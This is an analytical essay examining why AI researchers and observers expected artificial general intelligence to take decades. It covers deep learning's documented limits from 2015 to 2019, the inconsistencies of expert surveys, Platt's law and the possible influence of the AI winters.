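In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), the journalist Dylan Matthews describes a similar deference to others. After attending a 2015 conference of effective altruists, who try to use evidence to do as much good as possible, he complained in an article for Vox that speculation about AI was distracting them from global poverty and animal welfare. He was sceptical partly because mainstream institutions were not reacting. If AI was so important, he thought, computer scientists would be issuing joint warnings, and banks and insurers would be preparing for a shock. He also distrusted anything that resembled "futurism". He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing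 them, but an AI that could outsmart people required too many leaps of imagination.

His first rule has the same flaw as the behaviour in the smoke-filled room. If every institution waits for the others, an observer can learn nothing from their calm. The second rule is harder to dismiss, because Matthews points to the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where long chains of speculation went badly wrong. He was an outsider in 2015, so his account is better evidence of how educated observers judged the field than of how researchers did.

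Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (2023) that he used to think human-level AI was "decades to centuries away", because the systems in his own laboratory were so incompetent compared with people. When ChatGPT came out, he first looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed clear progress in reasoning, probably without any fundamental change in design beyond more computation and better or longer training. This undercut arguments, including some in his own papers, that deliberate reasoning required ingredients that existing systems lacked. He revised his estimate to 5 to 20 years, with 90% confidence.

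Bengio also suspects that psychology played a part, since people want to believe their work does good and avoid thoughts that threaten this belief. He mainly applies this to the risks of AI, but those risks are easier to ignore if AGI seems distant. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he said most researchers had expected systems as competent as ChatGPT and GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years, and human-level AI in perhaps 50. These waits are shorter than "centuries", so his recollections do not give a single earlier forecast.

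Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, used to think that AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", as quoted in The Decoder. Sara Brown writes in *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* that he had long believed computer models were less powerful than the brain. By 2025 he was telling interviewers that AGI could arrive in ten years or less, Fortune reports. A general reluctance to expect rapid change can't explain his earlier, long timeline for AGI. In Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026), he recalls predicting in 2016 that radiologists would no longer be reading scans in about five years, which turned out to be far too early.

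Hofstadter's account best fits Yudkowsky's argument about present tools. In a 2023 interview with Amy Jo Kim (*Doug Hofstadter*), he said he had learned to program around 1960, when one typing error could ruin a program. Computers seemed so rigid to him that he expected anything close to a human mind to take hundreds of years. Deep Blue, the Go programs and better machine translation weakened this belief, and language models overturned it. He was also surprised that so much could come from networks in which signals travel in only one direction.

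None of these five people, in these accounts, gives the AI winters or the failed predictions of the 1960s as a reason for having expected a long wait. They mention instead weak systems, rigid machines, a belief in the brain's superiority and the wish for a comfortable view of their own work. Only Yudkowsky mentions the winters, and he was describing other people. But people can misjudge the sources of their opinions, so the winters may still have influenced these five. Bengio began his research career in 1986 and Hofstadter had followed the subject since about 1960, so both had seen at least one winter.

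### Could anyone have known?

Aaronson accepts that he was wrong but writes that, even in hindsight, he knows of no principle by which he should have predicted what happened. Researchers still understand too little about why deep learning works to predict which abilities will appear at which scale. Almost nobody, including most experts, foresaw how neural networks would develop from about 2012. Ray Kurzweil did better than most, but he gave such exact dates for so many predictions that a careful reader had reason to doubt his method.

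Commenters on the same post gave similar answers when Aaronson asked who had seen the boom coming. Misha Belkin, who studies the theory of machine learning, wrote that in 2010 the field's best theory implied that no existing method could make such progress, and that new methods might have taken 100 or even 1,000 years. That long forecast was based on a theory that later proved inadequate. Ernest Davis, who had written most of the Winograd schemas, said he had not foreseen the boom in 2010, in 2016 or even in 2019, when language models beat his test.

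The people who expected AGI sooner often expected it to come by a different route. According to Aaronson, Yudkowsky thought someone would discover a revolutionary "key" to intelligence, whereas progress came from making neural networks larger. Yudkowsky's 2017 essay partly supports this account. He thought it obvious that AlphaGo's method would not scale to AGI, and he wrote that nobody could tell how many more insights were needed. His doubts about long timelines did not rest on a correct prediction of how AI would progress.

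Yet a forecaster can expect something to arrive early without knowing how. Suppose there were five independent routes to AGI, each with only a 10% chance of succeeding within 20 years. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41, or 41%,

even though a sceptic could give a good argument against each of the five. Someone who considered only the most familiar route and found it unpromising would have said 10%. The same arithmetic can mislead in the other direction, because routes that share an obstacle are not independent, and a person can always invent more of them. A defender of early dates therefore had to show that several of the routes were real possibilities.

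The other option was to trust the people with the best records, whatever their methods. Peter Norvig, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, described this dilemma in a comment on Aaronson's post. He thought some of Kurzweil's forecasts were wildly optimistic and rested on little more than the assumption that an exponential curve would continue. But Kurzweil's past forecasts had turned out better than Norvig's own. Norvig wrote that he had not resolved the conflict but had come to lean towards Kurzweil over the years.

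## The case for long timelines from deep learning's limits in 2015–2019

In 2019, people who doubted that AGI was near could cite published experiments from the previous four years in which leading neural networks failed at things people find easy, so they did not have to rely on old disappointments. Several of the researchers who ran these experiments argued that AGI would need new ideas as well as larger networks. If they were right, people with long timelines were not underreacting to deep learning's successes, because they were also taking its failures into account.

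### Game-playing systems that needed too much practice

In 2015 DeepMind published the Deep Q-Network (DQN), which learned Atari games from the screen's pixels and the score. It used reinforcement learning, trying actions and favouring those that led to reward, and matched or beat human-level performance on 29 of 49 games. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) examined a game it played badly, Frostbite, in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. The professional player in the comparison had practised each game for about two hours. DQN trained on about 924 hours of play, reusing each frame about eight more times, but still reached less than 10% of human-level performance.

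Two of the researchers then tried Frostbite. After watching an expert on YouTube for two minutes, both matched the professional's score within 20 minutes of practice. Lake and colleagues speculated that people quickly work out what a game's objects and goal are. A person can also switch at once to a new goal, such as getting the lowest possible score, while DQN would need retraining. The researchers proposed that machines needed several "core ingredients" of human thought, including an intuitive grasp of physics and of other minds, models of cause and effect, and the ability to build new ideas from known parts.

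A reviewer objected that the comparison was unfair, because people bring years of experience to a new game while DQN starts from nothing. Lake and colleagues agreed and replied that machines would therefore have to start with rich prior knowledge too.

The gap had narrowed by 2016, with two improved versions of DQN reaching 83% and 96% of the professional's Frostbite score, though they still needed far more practice. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Doesn't Work Yet* (Irpan, 2018) looked at Atari games more broadly. The 2015 DQN did not reach human level on the median game even after 200 million frames. One system from 2017 needed 70 million, and another from the same year needed 18 million, or about 83 hours of play. Irpan, who worked on robotics at Google Brain, stressed that this was a very long time for games that most people pick up within minutes.

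But the same figures show at least an elevenfold improvement in about two years. At that pace, the further improvement of about 40-fold needed to get from 83 hours to the professional's two would take a little over three years. Nobody could be sure the pace would continue, but the size of the gap alone did not suggest decades.

About two years after Irpan's post, Tessler replied in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Works* that new algorithms had dealt with most of the problems, including the need for so much practice. The bigger change was that developers stopped using reinforcement learning to train models from scratch. In 2018, Irpan had listed as one possible way forward training a model by some other method first and using reinforcement learning only to refine it. Irpan (2024) reports that this is roughly what happened, with language models first trained on internet text.

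This greatly reduced the training a system needs for each new task, but not the total amount of data it needs. Irpan writes that by 2024 developers had already gone beyond trying to train on everything on the internet and were paying for more data. Deep learning still needs a lot of data, but developers found enough that this need held them back much less than critics had expected.

### Unreliable reinforcement learning

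Reinforcement learning was also erratic. A training run depends on random numbers, which a program generates from a starting value called a seed. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, trained one algorithm ten times to make a simulated two-legged figure run, changing only the seed. They split the ten runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. The difference between the averages was statistically significant (p = 0.0016), as if the groups came from different algorithms. Some well-known papers of the time had averaged fewer than five runs.

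The choice of code also affected scores. With the same type of network, three published implementations of this algorithm scored about 1,939, 834 and 205 on the running task. A researcher who read that a new method had beaten an old one often could not tell whether the method, the code or luck was responsible.

Irpan's program for balancing a simulated pendulum, one of the simplest tasks in the field, succeeded in seven runs out of ten after he had fixed all its bugs, and he wrote that "a 30% failure rate counts as working." He attributed much of the trouble to exploration, because a system that never finds a reward has nothing to learn from, and one that finds a mediocre strategy early may stick to it. Researchers had proposed remedies since the 1980s, but he knew of none that worked consistently everywhere, and he doubted that one would appear soon. He wrote that many of the field's problems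 "feel fundamentally difficult," but he saw no reason why deep reinforcement learning couldn't work, given more time.

Reinforcement learning results are still noisy. The guide *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that "a single lucky seed is not evidence". *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a 2021 re-analysis in which several widely cited improvements on an Atari benchmark vanished or reversed once statistical uncertainty was taken into account. Some of the field's apparent progress was therefore luck, which is a reason not to put too much weight on the elevenfold gain.

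However, the noise now matters less. People who refine language models with reinforcement learning told Irpan that almost any algorithm gives acceptable results if the data on users' preferences are good. This is probably because a language model already produces sensible answers before this stage, so it does not have to find its first reward by chance. The weakness Irpan identified has lasted at least eight years, but developers have worked around it.

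### Systems that were easy to fool

The broadest critique of the period came from the psychologist Gary Marcus, whose *Deep Learning* (2018) listed ten limits of the method. One was its weakness to adversarial examples, which are inputs designed or altered to cause a mistake. Researchers had got image classifiers to mistake lightly defaced stop signs for speed-limit signs, and 3D-printed turtles for rifles. Marcus dated the problem's discovery to 2013 and noted that four years of active research had produced no robust solution. He thought this weakness suggested that the patterns networks pick up are more superficial than they first appear.

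Jia and Liang (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems*, found a similar weakness in systems that read text. They used SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions about Wikipedia paragraphs. On a measure that gives partial credit for answers that overlap with the right one, the best system scored 84.7%, close to the human score of 91.2%.

Jia and Liang wrote a program that turned each question into a statement about something else, paid people to correct the statement's grammar, and added it to the end of the paragraph the question was about. One paragraph said that John Elway had played in Super Bowl XXXIII at the age of 38. The added sentence said that a quarterback called Jeff Dean had worn number 37 in "Champ Bowl XXXIV". Asked which quarterback was 38 in Super Bowl XXXIII, a system that had correctly answered "John Elway" now answered "Jeff Dean". Across sixteen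 systems, the average score fell from 75% to 36%.

That test was harsh, because for each question Jia and Liang used whichever of up to five sentences lowered the score most. People's scores also fell, from 92.6% to 79.5%, partly because anyone who answers five versions of a question is likely to get one wrong. With a single sentence picked at random, people lost only 3.4 points, but the sixteen systems still lost about 29 on average. The systems were largely looking for words that resembled the question. Anyone who extrapolated the SQuAD scores would have expected machines to match people soon, but would have misjudged what matching scores meant about the machines' ability to read.

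Language models have since become much better readers, but the wider weakness remains. People still find wordings that get chatbots to break their own rules, and neither larger models nor new training methods have stopped this. The weakness is a serious obstacle wherever someone has a motive to deceive the system, but it is weaker evidence about when machines will be able to do most intellectual work, because much of that work involves no opponent.

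### Failure to recombine known parts

A person who learns a new verb, such as "to dax", immediately understands "dax twice" and "sing and dax". Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether neural networks could do the same. Their SCAN dataset has 20,910 commands built from 13 words, and each command corresponds to exactly one sequence of actions. For example, "jump thrice" means JUMP JUMP JUMP. They trained each of 180 network designs five times on some of the commands and tested it on others.

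| What was new in the test | Best accuracy |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Commands that require longer action sequences than any in training | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" inside longer commands, after training on the phrase alone | 90.3% |
| "Jump" inside longer commands, after training on the word alone | 1.2% |

The difference between the last two rows reflects what the networks had seen in training. They had seen the action of turning left in many combinations, because it also occurs in commands such as "walk left", but they had seen jumping only on its own. Lake and Baroni found the same weakness in a small translation experiment, where a network that had learned "I am daxy" could translate only one of eight other sentences containing the word. They concluded that the networks lacked a fundamental component, the ability to extract systematic rules from examples.

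The result survived some criticism. *Jump to better conclusions* (Bastings, Baroni and colleagues, 2018) showed that SCAN did not always test the kind of generalization its designers intended, and that networks that did well on it could fail at translating actions back into commands. *Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes later work in which convolutional networks, another type, did better on SCAN but made errors that followed no pattern, so they had not fully mastered the rules either.

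Critics had made this complaint about neural networks since the 1980s, and Marcus had done a simpler experiment in 1997. He trained small networks to repeat binary numbers but showed them only even ones. They could then repeat some even numbers they had not seen, but failed on every odd one, answering 14 when he gave them 15. Even numbers in binary all end in 0, so nothing in training had required the networks to produce a final 1. Adding units or layers did not help. Marcus argued that networks can fill in gaps between their training examples but cannot go beyond them.

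Lake and Baroni's own data suggested that more varied examples would ease the problem. When they added eight different commands that combined "jump" with other words, accuracy on the remaining "jump" commands rose to 38.3%. It reached 77.8% with 16 such commands and 88.4% with 32. The networks did not need a rule if they had enough varied examples. A model that learns from a large part of the internet has seen most common words in far more than 32 combinations, and Irpan notes that such models can do a wide range of tasks without examples of those tasks. More data and larger models therefore overcame much of the practical problem. A forecast of what machines will be able to do does not depend on whether the models learned rules in Lake and Baroni's sense.

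### Common sense

Marcus and Ernest Davis had collected questions that people answer without special training, such as whether a polyester shirt could go into a salad, or whether pushing a pin into a carrot leaves the hole in the carrot or in the pin. Marcus thought deep learning had little to offer on such questions, and he took them as a sign that "entirely different sorts of tools" were needed alongside it.

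There was less evidence for this limit than for the others. Lake and Baroni had tested 180 network designs and Jia and Liang had tested sixteen systems, but Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had tried these questions with deep learning. He predicted failure from his general account of how networks learn.

Deep learning overcame this limit faster than any of the others. Language models reached 90% on Winograd schemas less than two years after Marcus's essay, and today's chatbots easily answer questions about shirts and carrots. This did not take entirely different tools, since language models are also neural networks.

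Practical common sense in the physical world has come much more slowly. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had demonstrated, even in a laboratory, a robot that could navigate the steps and clutter of almost any American home. He also knew of no solid demonstration of a robot helping an elderly person with even one task, such as getting out of bed or washing. One of the companies he founded has put 55 million cleaning robots into homes, so he knows the problem well.

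How much this matters depends on the definition. AGI defined as the ability to do intellectual work does not require such a robot, but the 2016 survey's HLMI does, because it covers every task. Progress in language has not yet refuted a late date for HLMI that was based on robotics.

### The argument from learning theory

These experiments showed what networks could not yet do. Learning theory also gave a reason to think they would not improve much. Belkin recalled in the comment on Aaronson's post that in 2010 the theory seemed to rule out such progress.

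Belkin does not spell out the theory, but a standard result of the kind, in simplified form, is

error on new examples ≤ error on training examples + √(d/n),

where n is the number of training examples and d measures how many different patterns the model is able to fit. For a neural network, d is at least roughly as large as the number of adjustable connections. A model with many connections and few examples can memorize its training data, so doing well on them proves little. The image-recognition network that set off the deep-learning boom in 2012 had 60 million adjustable values and learned from about one million images. The last term is then √60, or about 7.7. Since an error rate cannot be higher than 1, the formula promises nothing at all.

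But the lack of a guarantee doesn't prove that a network will fail. The formula has to hold for every possible problem, including ones with no useful structure, while real photographs and sentences have many regularities. The 2012 network worked very well. A researcher could reasonably have cited the theory in 2010, but by 2019 deep learning had been succeeding without such a guarantee for seven years.

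Belkin concludes that researchers overestimated both their theoretical understanding and the complexity of human intelligence. He does not think anyone in 2010 could have foreseen the progress that followed, given the methods available then or variations on them. If he is right, a forecast of long timelines in 2010 was a reasonable conclusion from a mistaken theory rather than a failure to consider evidence, but the same forecast in 2019 needed a different argument.

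### From limits to dates

Few of the critics used the limits they listed to predict when AGI would arrive. Lake and colleagues restricted their argument to AI meant to learn and think as people do, and said it had "little pertinence" to other approaches. Their paper gives good reasons to doubt that the networks of 2016 resembled human minds, but a machine could do a person's work without having a humanlike mind.

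Marcus also focused on methods, arguing that researchers would have to combine deep learning with other techniques to reach AGI. He conceded that with infinite data and computing power, there might be little need for any other technique. His case therefore depended largely on data and computing power staying too scarce for a network's training to cover most of the inputs it might receive. That was plausible in 2018, but it was a claim about supply, which experiments on small networks could not test.

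François Chollet, a Google researcher and the creator of a popular deep-learning library, gave Marcus some support. Marcus quotes him as saying in December 2017 that deep learning had reached diminishing returns on most of the problems it had transformed, such as vision and speech. In 2019 Chollet argued that researchers should measure intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills, given its prior knowledge and experience, rather than by how well it performs a skill after unlimited practice. By that measure, DQN's 924 hours counted heavily against it. But a system that learns inefficiently can still become very capable if someone pays for the training, so a low score on Chollet's measure does not imply that AGI, if defined by performance, is far off.

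Brooks (2018) published *My Dated Predictions*, a long list of dated forecasts about self-driving cars, AI and space travel, on 1 January 2018. He expected no robot as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog before 2048. He expected a robot with any real idea of its own existence, or of people's existence as a six-year-old understands it, only after 2050. He also expected researchers to agree between 2023 and 2027 on the "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning.

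These are earliest dates, so his 50% dates would have been later. They are hard to compare with the surveys because his predictions concern robots and require understanding as well as performance. His general reason was that people underestimate how long new technologies take to spread after a successful demonstration. That is a good reason to expect self-driving taxis to arrive late, but it does not apply to the 2016 survey, whose instructions were to consider only whether a machine was feasible.

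Irpan made the clearest link between the limits and a forecast. In 2015 he gave AGI a 50% chance of arriving by 2050. He later defined AGI as AI that matches people at 95% or more of economically valuable work. He recalls thinking then that existing models lacked several things, and he was not convinced that more computation would supply them. By 2020 he had seen many successes from larger models and moved the 50% date to 2045. In 2024 he left it there but moved the date for a 10% chance from 2035 to 2028. Looking back, he thinks he was right that something important was happening as models grew, but wrong about how many new ideas it would take to use it.

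### Did the limits justify decades?

All of these limits were real when researchers described them, and some still are. It is harder to say whether they justified forecasts of several decades, because a list of current failures does not show how long each will last. Common sense seemed to need the most radical change but improved dramatically in about two years. Adversarial examples have been a problem for thirteen years, even though they looked like a more technical fault.

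Age offers some guidance. Suppose a limit has lasted a years so far, and there is no reason to think we are near the beginning or the end of its life. A common rule of thumb then puts the chance that it disappears within the next t years at

t / (a + t).

One simple rule estimates the chance that a problem will be solved from how long it has been open. In 2019, critics had been saying for about 31 years that neural networks could not recombine known parts, so the rule gives a 24% chance of a solution within ten years. Adversarial examples had been known for six years, which gives 63%. But the older problem eased first. The rule treats all past years alike, although researchers in the 1980s could not have tried networks of the size that later became possible.

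A limit can also last for decades even when overcoming it requires no new ideas. *Why are deep learning technologists so overconfident?* points out that a 1986 paper contained almost all the core technical ideas behind deep learning, but that data and computers were too limited to show how well they worked until about 2012. But the essay also warns that although deep-learning researchers have often proved sceptics wrong, they may not overcome the next obstacle, particularly if it is of a different kind.

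The best defence of long timelines is that AGI needed several missing pieces, and the last one to arrive would set the date. Suppose each piece has a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with the same chance in every year until it does. If k pieces arrive independently, the chance of having all of them within T years is

P(T) = (1 − 2^(−T/10))^k.

With one missing piece, AGI has a 50% chance of arriving within 10 years. With two, it takes 18 years to reach 50%, and with five it takes 29. A researcher in 2019 who counted five independent gaps and was fairly optimistic about each would have estimated 2048, close to Irpan's dates, even with no memory of an AI winter and no reluctance to update.

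This defence depends on the pieces being separate, and the critics' own work gave reasons to doubt that. Marcus listed ten limits but wrote that many of them, including the need for large amounts of data, vulnerability to being fooled and weak open-ended inference, could be seen as extensions of one fundamental problem, the failure to generalize beyond the training data. If he was right, a single advance could ease many of them together. Training on very large amounts of text did improve reading, recombination and common sense at about the same time.

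This does not prove that the wait would be short, because one deep problem can take longer to solve than five shallow ones. But a researcher in 2019 had no good way to tell whether the limits had one cause or many. Someone who thought the two cases equally likely, and kept the ten-year assumption, would have given AGI a 27% chance by 2029 and a 50% chance by about 2039. Someone certain that there were five separate gaps would have given it a 3% chance by 2029.

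## The case that the survey numbers were not real forecasts

A researcher who listed what AI still lacked and estimated how long each piece would take could have arrived at a date around 2050, but few people do that calculation to answer a survey. If most respondents had no settled belief about when AGI would arrive, they gave a number because they were asked for one, and their answers were not real forecasts, whether biased or cautious.

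In *Through a Glass Darkly*, the blogger Scott Alexander compares the AI surveys with a 2010 poll in which more people supported letting "gays" serve in the military than letting "homosexuals" serve. He doubts that anyone thought the two words meant different things. Many people had no firm opinion and formed one on the spot, so a friendlier word could change their answer. Alexander suspects that many AI researchers answered the same way. Someone who had invented a computer-vision program knew a lot about vision, but might never have thought about when machines would be able to do everything.

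### The effect of wording

The best evidence for this view is that the 2016 survey's forecasts were 45 years for HLMI but 122 years for full automation of labour. HLMI requires machines that can do every task, including all those that make up people's jobs, so it can't arrive before full automation. The simple medians that AI Impacts reports are also inconsistent, at 40 years for HLMI and 90 for full automation. The median for automating the single job of AI researcher was 50 years, also later than HLMI. When the surveyors asked for probabilities instead of dates, the median chance within 20 years was 10% for HLMI and 0.01% for full automation.

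The order of the questions may explain part of this difference. Before dating full automation, respondents dated the automation of several particular jobs, including one they expected to be among the last to be automated. The median for that job was 100 years. Thinking about such a hard case first may have led them to give later dates than people who saw only an abstract definition. Some may also have been thinking of when employers would adopt the machines, although the question asked only when they could be built. If the hard cases caused the difference, the full-automation dates were more considered, and the well-known date of 2061 was closer to a first reaction. Measuring how far researchers underreacted therefore requires choosing between a forecast of 2061 and one of 2138.

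People also gave longer timelines when asked for a probability instead of a date. In 2016, respondents gave a median of 40 years when asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of HLMI, but a median probability of 30% when asked how likely HLMI was within 40 years. Zhang and colleagues found the same effect in 2019, with timelines 57% shorter when people were asked for dates.

The effect is less consistent for single tasks. Patrick Levermore (2023), of the research group Rethink Priorities, checked ten of the 2016 survey's questions about narrower milestones. Asking for probabilities produced later forecasts for five, earlier forecasts for two and no difference for three.

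The inconsistencies persisted even after researchers had thought more about AGI. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reports the raw answers from a 2023 repeat of the survey. The median 50% date for HLMI was now only 20 years away, but people who gave probabilities put the chance within 20 years at 30%. The median 50% date for full automation was still 70 years away. Adamczewski also found that other people had cited the HLMI date far more often than the full-automation date. When he combined the two questions, the 50% date was 2073, compared with 2047 for HLMI alone.

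So either many researchers still had no settled belief in 2023, or wording also sways people who do have one. The second is quite plausible, because someone can sincerely believe that AGI is "not close, but likely this century" and answer 40 years on one form and 80 on another. Such a vague belief can still be biased or well founded, even though the exact date given means little.

Some evidence also suggests that the answers were not arbitrary. The gap between researchers with first degrees from Asia and those with first degrees from North America appeared again in 2019, which would have been unlikely if people had been picking numbers at random. The gap might still come from different customs about what sounds reasonable. More than half of the 2016 respondents who answered a question about how much they disagreed with the typical researcher about HLMI said "not much". Since the forecasts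 varied widely, the respondents had probably not discussed the subject much.

### Platt's law

If people choose a number because it sounds reasonable, they may give the same number of years whenever they are asked. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years, but acknowledged Charles Platt's point that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the last thirty years. To avoid doing the same, Vinge gave fixed dates, adding that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. Others turned Platt's remark into "Platt's law", which holds that every forecast puts AGI about thirty years after the forecast is made.

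Alexander explains that thirty years is a convenient answer because it is too far away for anyone to ask which current research will succeed, but near enough that the forecaster does not have to name an obstacle that nobody can overcome. Listeners may live to see AGI, but the forecaster will probably have retired by then.

Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, used the law against a 2020 Open Philanthropy report whose median date was 2050. His essay is an imaginary dialogue in which he gives Open Philanthropy a good reply: a sound method might point to 2050 in any year, and its users might happen to publish it in 2020. A single forecast cannot show whether its date came from a sound method or from a habit of placing AGI a fixed number of years away. If people repeat the forecast later and nothing surprising has happened, a sound method should give roughly the same date, whereas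 a habit would make the date later by the number of years that have passed.

Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*, looked for such habits in 257 predictions about AI dating back to the 1950s, which two researchers at the Singularity Institute had collected from the literature. Only 95 gave a timeline, and these came in different forms, so Armstrong reduced each to a single year. He took the midpoint of a range, the year by which the forecaster thought AI had a 50% chance of arriving if one was given, and the median expert if a source reported several opinions. If a forecaster gave a date only for partial or superhuman AI, he used that date unchanged. He also had to decide whether phrases such as "within thirty years" meant a range or an end date, a choice that could move the result by fifteen years.

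Armstrong and Sotala classed 62 predictions as expert, and 21 of them (34%) gave a date 16 to 25 years away. So did 13 of the other 33 (39%), and the 15 predictions that had already failed showed a similar pattern. Armstrong and Sotala also found little support for the idea that people predict AGI will arrive near the end of their own lives, since only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the forecaster's expected death.

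Armstrong and Sotala's comparison of experts with non-experts rests on a mistake. Grace (2016) found in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012* that they had misread a spreadsheet column, which recorded how people had reached their predictions, not whether they were experts. Kurzweil and Moravec were in both groups. Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post with the same title.

Armstrong then split the predictions by profession. Among researchers working on AGI, 54% of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27% among other AI researchers. In the second group, 23% of predictions were more than 75 years ahead. The habit was therefore much weaker in the group most like the 2016 survey's respondents.

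AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* is a 65-entry version of the same collection, without duplicates or survey summaries. The correlation between the year of a prediction and the predicted wait is only 0.13, so the wait stayed roughly constant. But people made most of these predictions within twenty years of one another, which left little time for the wait to change. Public statements also gave dates about a decade earlier than surveys of similar people, perhaps because people with exciting views are keener to announce them. If people tend to speak up when they think AGI is about twenty years away, public predictions will always cluster around that distance, even if nobody repeats the same number.

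Repeated surveys are a better test of Platt's law. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reports that the expected wait for HLMI fell from 45 years in 2016 to 37 in 2022, which moved the expected date only from 2061 to 2059. This contradicts Platt's law, though the 2019 results fit it better because the expected wait had hardly shortened in three years.

### The 2022 repeat of the milestone questions

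The surveyors had also asked in 2016 about 32 narrower milestones, such as folding laundry and writing a high-school essay. They repeated these questions in the summer of 2022, when only 45 of about 740 respondents had taken part before. Alexander compared the two sets of answers and found that the median date had moved three years later. It would not have moved if respondents had kept to the same calendar dates, and it would have moved six years later if they had kept predicting the milestones the same number of years away.

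Alexander's figures for individual tasks suggest something more complicated than a fixed distance for each.

| Median wait given in 2016 | Number of tasks | Change in date by 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Under ten years | 13 | 5 years later (median) |
| Exactly ten years | 15 | 1 year later (median) |
| Twenty years or more | 4 | 4 to 29 years earlier |

Respondents' answers mostly moved towards five years, which was the exact median wait for 16 of the 32 tasks in 2022. These tasks included winning the World Series of Poker, up from three years in 2016, and matching the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition, down from 35. Ten years had been almost as popular an answer in 2016. These round numbers suggest that many people chose between "soon", "fairly soon" and "not soon" and then picked a figure to match.

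The 2022 respondents also gave future dates for milestones that AI had already reached. They expected AI to beat top poker players in 2027, but a program called Pluribus had done so in 2019, and Alexander's judges agreed that this met the milestone. They expected AI to write simple Python programs and sort pictures of unfamiliar objects into classes in 2025, but by Alexander's grading it had done both in 2021.

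Respondents may have assumed that a question about the future would not be about something AI had already done, and so interpreted it as describing a harder task. Alexander checked this with five milestones that no AI had met at the time of the survey but that, in his judges' view, ChatGPT met about three months later. These questions were not misleading in that way, but the median forecasts were still four to ten years.

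Much of this could reflect ignorance rather than a lack of beliefs. In the 2016 survey, each respondent estimated dates for four randomly chosen tasks, so a vision specialist might have had to judge progress in poker. The grading is also partly a matter of opinion. Levermore, writing in March 2023, did not count the high-school essay as achieved, while Alexander did.

Respondents in 2022 were also poor at judging which tasks AI would do first. Alexander puts the correlation between predicted and actual order at about 0.1 to 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. The task they expected soonest was beating the best players of the video game Angry Birds, which no AI had done when he wrote. But the median forecast was five years for half of the tasks, so the answers could hardly have matched any order well.

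### How the same answer can be right once

The 2016 forecasts had looked good, with about as many milestones arriving early as late. Alexander thinks this was partly luck. Suppose people always say that a task is d years away. If they answer in year Y and the task is achieved in year T, their error is

error = (Y + d) − T.

With d fixed, the error grows by one year each year. If AI achieves a task in 2023, a respondent who always says "seven years" is exactly right in 2016. In 2022 the same respondent predicts 2029, which is six years too late. A single survey therefore can't show whether good forecasts came from knowledge or from a fixed number that happened to be right that year.

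Levermore's analysis partly rebuts this view. He gave the 2016 forecasts a Brier score, which is the mean squared gap between the stated probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. The real answers scored 0.21. When he randomly reassigned the 32 sets of dates among the milestones, the score worsened to 0.31. Respondents therefore seem to have known something about which tasks were easier, so not all of their numbers were meaningless.

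However, Levermore tried only one random assignment, which happened to score worse than the average of 0.27 across all possible assignments of his probabilities. About one in nine of those assignments scores at least as well as the real answers. The 2016 forecasts probably held some information, but this test is weak evidence of that. It also provides little evidence about the HLMI forecasts, because a person can know that poker is easier than proving theorems and have no idea when machines will do everything.

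### When a constant distance is a failure to update

Repeating the same distance is sometimes correct. Suppose AGI depends on one discovery that has the same chance h of happening in every year. The 50% date is then always about

ln 2 / h

years away, however long people have already waited. With a 2.3% chance each year, the right answer is "thirty years" in 1990, in 2000 and in 2020. But this holds only while forecasters learn nothing new about h. If programs are visibly improving, or researchers are getting far more computing power, someone who still says "thirty years" must have a reason to think that these things don't matter.

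For most of the milestones, respondents did not think the chance of success was constant from year to year. The 2016 median answers for six tasks, including transcribing speech, were 5 years for a 10% chance, 10 for 50% and 20 for 90%. A lognormal curve fits these three answers exactly. On that curve, if six years pass without success or other news, the 50% date should move about 1.3 years later, leaving a wait of a little over five years. Someone who still says "ten years" has moved the date six years later, as if there had been bad news.

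By this standard, the dates for the ten-year tasks should have moved closer, because there was a lot of AI progress in this period. By Alexander's grading, AI achieved six of those 15 tasks by the end of 2022, yet their dates moved later by a median of one year. A shift that small would have been about right for a period with no news. Researchers as a group had not taken in their own field's progress, though this does not show that individuals refused to change their minds, because most respondents were new.

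This view therefore still partly implies underreaction, since a person who gives a customary number whatever happens has, on paper, λ = 0 in the updating formula. But the cause is different, because that person may have no belief to update, whereas a biased forecaster has one and updates it too slowly. An AI winter could have lengthened the customary answer simply by making "twenty years" sound foolish and "forty years" sound sensible.

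## Whether memories of the AI winters lengthened the forecasts

If the AI winters made "forty years" sound more sensible than "twenty", researchers should have grown more cautious after the early failures. Those who knew that history best, whether they had worked through a winter or heard about one from teachers and colleagues, should also have given the latest dates.

### Caution after the early failures

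The best evidence that past failures mattered comes from Muehlhauser, who also read several histories of AI. He concludes that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because many had learned from the field's earlier optimism. One history he quotes describes older researchers warning younger colleagues against overclaiming when funding returned in the early 1980s. Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher, told Fortune magazine in 1982, "We're being whipsawed by our history." He feared that a new fad would again raise romantic hopes and end in disappointment.

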